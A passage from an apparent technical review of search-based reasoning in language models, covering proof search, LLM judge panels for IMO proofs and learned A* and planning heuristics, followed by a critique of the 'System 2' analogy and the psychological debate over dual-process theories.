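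Most of the gain probably comes from splitting the proof, not from the predictions. LEVER read 17.9 million input tokens per problem, compared with 42.0 million for the single conversation, which rereads the whole history at each turn. LEVER rarely rejected a split because of the predictions alone, although it also used them to decide which lemmas to prove without further splitting. Moalla and colleagues' loop also did worse with long contexts, solving 72 of 100 problems when it summarised its work every ten turns and 60 when it did so every 200.

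### Sixteen judges instead of a checker

Proofs in ordinary language have no compiler. NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO, which Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, uses a panel of language-model judges instead:

1. Three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model write 384 complete proofs.
2. Two of the versions judge each proof eight times each, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for serious errors.
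3. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1.
4. If it accepts none, the model revises up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs using the judges' criticisms, and the system returns to step 2, for up to eight rounds.

Moshkov and colleagues require the panel to be unanimous because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, while a correct proof that the panel rejects stays in the pool, where the model can revise it or the system can submit it at the end. They tested looser rules on 300 proofs, treating the scores of a separate jury of three frontier models as correct.

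| Judgments required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Allowing two dissenting votes can let through many more wrong proofs. If each judge independently approved a wrong proof 75% of the time, 1% of wrong proofs would get all 16 votes and 20% would get at least 14. Under the same assumption, 63% would get at least 12 votes, but only 25.4% did. The wrong proofs therefore differ in how convincing they are, and a minority convince nearly every judge. The sample is small and deliberately includes many difficult proofs, and the 95% interval for the 17% figure runs from 6.5% to 27.9%.

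Requiring a unanimous verdict cannot catch an error that all the judges share. The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that the panel accepted. One of the other two relied on an invalid symmetry argument and was wrong, yet it had passed all 16 judgments and eight more from the third version of the model.

At the IMO, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, whose proofs both the panel and the jury had overrated. The run generated 2.31 billion tokens. h1, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the generator and Lean as the checker, proved all six problems at about $8 each. The two systems used different models, so the checker explains only part of the difference.

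Adding proofs from a different version helped more than adding proofs from the same one. On 30 practice problems, doubling one version's first-round proofs from 128 to 256 raised the jury's total score from 135 to 139. Adding 64 proofs from another version instead, which took about as many tokens, raised it to 159.

Checking can be worth the computation even when it is inexact. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested language models on questions that require long web searches. GLM-4.5 needed about 75 search calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. A majority vote over eight runs was right 35.7% of the time. Using about 560 more calls for further runs raised this to 40.8%, while using about 100 to check the existing answers raised it to 45%.

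### Puzzles and planning

Lean proofs have exact states and exact checks, but no program can list every useful tactic, so a model still has to propose them. Puzzles and classical planning problems also have exact rules for moves. In Sokoban, a program can record the positions of the player and the boxes, list every legal move, merge routes that reach the same position and recognise a solved puzzle. A bad heuristic can make the search slow or the solution long, but it cannot make the program accept an illegal solution.

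Gupta and Li (2024), in *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Large Language Models*, trained language models to improve A*'s heuristic on mazes, Sokoban and sliding-tile puzzles. Each model starts from a quick admissible estimate and predicts the residual, which is the true distance minus that estimate. If a maze exit is 5 squares away ignoring walls and 9 by the shortest route, the residual is 4. The training examples are positions on the shortest paths of puzzles that A* has already solved, where the true distance to the goal is known.

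On Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, A* examined on average 8.4 times as many nodes with the quick estimate as with the trained model. The trained model can overestimate, so the heuristic is no longer admissible, and only 74% of the solutions were the shortest possible. The solutions were still close to the shortest, with the ratio of the shortest length to the length found averaging 0.98. Across the three kinds of puzzle, the trained model reduced search steps by a factor of at most 15 and running time by a factor of at most 5, because the model has to run at each expansion.

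Gupta and Li also added random errors to exact distances in mazes. Accurate distances in the last third of the route helped A* more than accurate ones in the first third. Unlike beam search, A* can recover from an early mistake.

A language model can also write the heuristic as a program, so the model doesn't have to run during the search. Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had models write several Python heuristics for each kind of planning problem, tested each one on training problems with greedy best-first search, and kept the best. The chosen heuristics solved many more unseen problems than the leading general-purpose heuristics and were competitive with the strongest method that learns a heuristic for each kind of problem. The planner was unoptimised Python, while the competing methods used fast C++ code.

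The heuristics in this approach don't have to be admissible or even sensible. The tests eliminate poor ones. The planner applies only legal moves, so any plan it returns is valid, though not necessarily the shortest. The approach requires a formal description of the states, moves and goal, which is available for block stacking but not for most questions people ask a language model.

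## The claim that search gives a model "System 2" thinking

Most questions people ask a language model lack the formal description a planner needs. Researchers who use search to answer such questions often justify it by comparing ordinary text generation to fast, intuitive human thinking ("System 1") and saying that search adds slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). The terms come from psychology, where researchers still dispute them.

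### Two kinds of thinking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Dual-process theories explain such cases with two kinds of thinking, a quick one that produces the 10-cent answer and a slower one that can check and correct it.

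*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) traces dual-process theories to the 1970s and 1980s. Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 and used them again with Richard West in 2000. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them widely known. According to the summary of the book in *MTMT* (2024), System 1 works quickly and automatically, with little effort and no sense of conscious control, while System 2 directs attention to effortful work such as complex calculations. Evans and Stanovich explain that in both Kahneman's account and their own, the fast process supplies a default answer and the slow process may or may not intervene. In other theories, the two processes run in parallel and compete.

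### How the terms entered work on search

Yao, Yu and colleagues wrote in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) that a model's choices of single tokens are "reminiscent of 'System 1'" and might benefit from "a more deliberate 'System 2' planning process" that keeps several alternatives open, judges them, looks ahead and backtracks. They took the idea of a tree from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who from the 1950s described problem solving as search through partial solutions, so the case for search never depended on dual-process theory.

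Wang and colleagues, who developed Q\*, describe System 1 as "fast, instinctive but less accurate" and say that a model has "no way to devote more computational efforts to solve difficult problems". Chatziveroglou concludes that A\*-decoding adds "a 'System 2' search over reasoning paths" to the "'System 1' fluency of language models". None of the three papers sets out a formal argument, but their reasoning amounts to this:

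1. A language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token and cannot go back.
2. Hard problems need deliberation.
3. Tree search is a form of deliberation.
4. Adding tree search to a model therefore improves its reasoning.

Other researchers apply the label to different things. In *LLM2* (2024), System 2 is a verifier that scores several candidates for the next token. In *Synergy-of-Thoughts* (2024), it is a larger model that corrects smaller ones when their confidence is low. *Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (2025) counts retrieved documents and worked examples in the prompt as System 2 methods. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, assign reward models that rank finished answers, as in best-of-N, to System 1.

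*Program Distillation* (2026) distinguishes four systems. Its System 2 is chain of thought, and its System 0 includes programs that a model writes and that then run without the model. By that criterion, A\* on a road map belongs to System 0, while Wang and colleagues count A\* with a language model as System 2. Because papers use the term so differently, a gain from "System 2" in one paper is no evidence for a gain in another.

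### Fixed computation per token, not per problem

An ordinary language model spends about the same computation on every token, but it can write more tokens for a harder problem. DeepSeek-R1, for example, produces thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes how a series of fast predictions then resembles a System 2 process, because for every new word the model re-reads the task and everything it has written so far, much as a person uses a notebook to solve a problem too long to hold in the head.

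A model can write that an earlier line was wrong, even though it cannot delete a token. Sharon argues that in chain-of-thought prompting the model commits to each step it writes. This described the short chains of 2023 fairly well. Reasoning models do retract steps, though many of their apparent corrections fix nothing. Beam search never returns to earlier prefixes, and Yao and colleagues used it, with a width of 5, for their best-known result, on the Game of 24. Only their crossword search returns to earlier prefixes.

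The distinction between the two systems is also hard to locate inside the model. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a model generates its reasoning and its final answer in the same way. They differ in training, which often rewards only the answer, so the reasoning can take any form that helps. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) suggests that writing out steps may work because each small step makes the correct answer more probable, which explains the benefit without comparing the model to human thought.

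If a model can deliberate in its own text, an outer search should be compared with that deliberation. Chatziveroglou's experiments don't include this test because they ran the Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. The closest comparison is with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, which solved 88.2% of MATH500 with an average of 1,276 tokens. Qwen3-8B with A\*-decoding reached the same accuracy with 23,037 tokens, 18 times as many. The ratio of computation is unknown because o1 may be a much larger model. Still, o1's result shows that a single chain can do the kind of reasoning that is claimed to require search.

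### Fast judgements inside a slow procedure

Search is slow because it makes many small judgements, but each one can be as quick as predicting a token. A\*-decoding takes a single reward token from its PRM for each prefix, and Q\* takes a number from its Q-value model. These scores are the kind of quick, learned response that the argument assigns to System 1, and they come from neural networks much like the generator.

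Tree of Thoughts comes closer to deliberation because GPT-4 writes out some reasoning before it judges. In the Game of 24, it tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers, rates the steps so far as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and does this three times. But the same model proposes and rates the steps, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both. In the crossword test, GPT-4 took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Such judgements sometimes led the search to abandon a crossword it had already solved.

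Yao and colleagues tested the search on 20 crosswords with and without this pruning. With pruning, it solved four puzzles and got 60% of the words right. Without pruning, it got only 41.5% of the words right, so the judgements helped overall. But the search without pruning also found the correct solutions to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed, although it returned only one of the four as its answer.

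They also let one model propose steps in the Game of 24 and another judge them. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

| | GPT-4 judges | GPT-3.5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Compared with using GPT-4 in both roles, a weaker judge lowered the score by 10 points and a weaker proposer lowered it by 43. Most of the difference therefore came from the proposer, which is System 1 in the analogy. The subtitle of *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), "Larger Models Excel in Generation, Not Discrimination", is consistent with this.

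Any deliberation is also done by the model and the search program together. Sharon describes the language model in these systems as a stateless component that the program calls to propose or rate a step. The program stores the alternatives, and the model's input usually contains only one prefix at a time, so the model, unlike a person, has no record of why another idea failed.

Psychologists also treat deliberation as several abilities. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* distinguishes four functions: controlling responses, generating them, justifying them and regulating the process. An outer search mainly controls responses, by holding some back and choosing among the others, while the model generates them.

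### The missing premise

Suppose a search draws six proposals at each step and its heuristic keeps one at random. The search generates alternatives, scores them and selects one, so it looks like deliberation. But a random pick from six independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw. The search therefore solves as many problems on average as one chain, while generating about six times as much text. Best-of-6 with a good final scorer would solve more problems with the same amount of text.

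Search guided by a heuristic that prefers wrong steps would do worse than a single chain. The claim that search improves reasoning therefore assumes that the heuristic picks right steps more often than chance. To justify the computation, the heuristic must be accurate enough for search to beat sampling complete chains. Chatziveroglou acknowledges part of this, noting that "misaligned heuristics can degrade search performance".

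Yao and colleagues wrote that the evaluations guiding a search need only be "approximately helpful for decision making". That held in the Game of 24, where a glance at the remaining numbers often shows whether 24 is still reachable. On longer mathematical solutions, where a strong generator is already right at most steps, search with an approximately helpful heuristic can do worse than best-of-N sampling.

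### Committing and comparing

The analogy does describe a real difference between committing to one step and comparing several. In the Game of 24, about 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had already failed after the first step. The model chooses the first few tokens of that step, such as "4 + 9", before it has worked out what the remaining numbers could make. A search can try several first steps and check which numbers each one leaves.

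Yao and colleagues compared their search with 100 independent chains per puzzle, counting a puzzle as solved if any chain solved it. Best-of-100 could not exceed that score. The chains solved 49% of puzzles with about 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle, and the search solved 74% with about 5,500. By their accounting, the search cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47. Even so, this comparison is much stronger evidence than the usual one with a single chain.

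The advantage was smaller on other tasks. In tests of 100 questions, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that depend more on knowledge. Yao and colleagues thought such search might be unnecessary for tasks GPT-4 already did well.

A model can also avoid committing to its first answer by revising it. In a creative writing task, GPT-4 rated the coherence of passages from 1 to 10. Passages written directly averaged 6.19, and those from the tree search averaged 7.56. When GPT-4 revised a directly written passage up to five times, the average rose to 7.67.

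### The dispute in psychology

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, concluded that two-system models "provide little scientific advance" and called for stricter definitions and tests. A main objection is that the features attributed to each system do not reliably occur together. For example, a process can be fast and conscious, or slow and wrong.

Evans and Stanovich conceded much of this. Both had already stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2, because they suggest that the brain has exactly two systems, and now write about Type 1 and Type 2 processes. They define Type 2 processes as those that depend on working memory and support hypothetical thinking, and Type 1 processes as those that run autonomously. Type 2 processes are typically slow, serial or conscious, but these features don't define them. Evans and Stanovich also call it a fallacy to believe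 that Type 1 processing always causes biases and Type 2 processing always gives correct responses. Arguing that search gives better answers because it is slower comes close to this fallacy.

In 2018, Melnikoff and Bargh renewed the criticism in *The Mythical Number Two*. They argued that nobody had shown that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability line up to form two types of thinking. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes their analysis of the bat-and-ball problem. The thought of 10 cents is uncontrollable, because no experiment has made people think of another number first, but it is also intentional, because it comes only to people trying to solve the problem.

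Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference, and that current theorists had already given up the lists of features said to occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, answered that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quoted recent passages in which their critics still described one type as fast and the other as slow.

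De Neys (2021) found no good evidence to decide whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and proposed setting the question aside. A later article by De Neys, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the assumption that some answers cannot be reached by intuition. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, propose dropping the distinction and treating reasoning as a decision based on several cues.

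Language models also give reason to doubt that intuition has a fixed limit. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT models on problems that, like the bat-and-ball problem, are designed to trigger a wrong first answer. The models solved the great majority of them, even when told to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation.

The later article by De Neys also questions how dual-process models explain the switch from intuition to deliberation. Systems that combine the two modes must likewise decide when to switch. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025) switches between direct answers and tree search, and *Synergy-of-Thoughts* calls its larger model when confidence is low. If the switch depends on the model's own confidence, it relies on another fast judgement, and the small models Theron tested were almost always confident even when they were wrong.

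### Training deliberation back into direct answers

People can turn effortful skills into automatic ones. *A Two-Systems Perspective for Computational Thinking* (2020) gives the example of braking while driving, which becomes a System 1 response after training. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They had a model answer with slower techniques that use intermediate text, then trained it to give the resulting answers directly. For several techniques, the trained model's direct answers were better than the original model's and took less computation than the slow technique.

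The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reports that the method failed for chain of thought. This may be because the model needs the intermediate steps to complete a calculation and cannot fit that work into the few tokens of a direct answer.

Reasoning models seem better able than ordinary models to make use of their own reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that these models can condense their own reasoning and solve hard problems almost as fast as they would answer directly. Ordinary models collapse when they have to rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating reasoning from another source. In *Program Distillation*, the reasoning produces a program, which can solve later problems of the same kind without a model.

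Which problems need deliberation therefore depends on what a model has already learned. A model can also be trained on the results of a search, as BFS-Prover was on the tactics in the proofs it had found. The exact checker matters in this training, because if the search accepted wrong answers, the model would learn them.

### What the analogy predicts

If search literally gave a model System 2 thinking, it should help on hard problems, and more search should help more. If the benefit depends on the heuristic's accuracy, search should help only where the heuristic is good enough for the generator, and hurt elsewhere. Both explanations fit the Game of 24, but only the second explains why the same algorithm stops benefiting from more candidates when it uses a weaker PRM, or why best-of-N overtakes search as the generator improves.

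Using a PRM that did no reasoning, A\*-decoding beat best-of-64 on the Llama models. This is evidence against another suggestion of the analogy, that the judge has to be slow.

The System 2 idea is more useful as advice on building a better heuristic. In the earlier test by Shan and colleagues, value models that reasoned before scoring chose better than those that scored directly. Someone who thinks of judging as deliberation might expect this, whereas the account based on accuracy does not explain where the heuristic's errors come from. But the gain came from letting the judge write more text, which a model can do without any tree. Predicting whether a search that uses this judge will beat best-of-N still requires knowing how often its choices are right and how much computation they take.
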